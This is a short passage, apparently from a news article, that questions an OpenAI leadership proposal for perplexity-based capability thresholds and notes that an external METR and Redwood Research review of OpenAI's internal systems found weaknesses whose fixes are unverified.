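But the proposal has serious gaps. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. They want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from internal code.

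Outside checks on OpenAI are generally still at an early stage. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.
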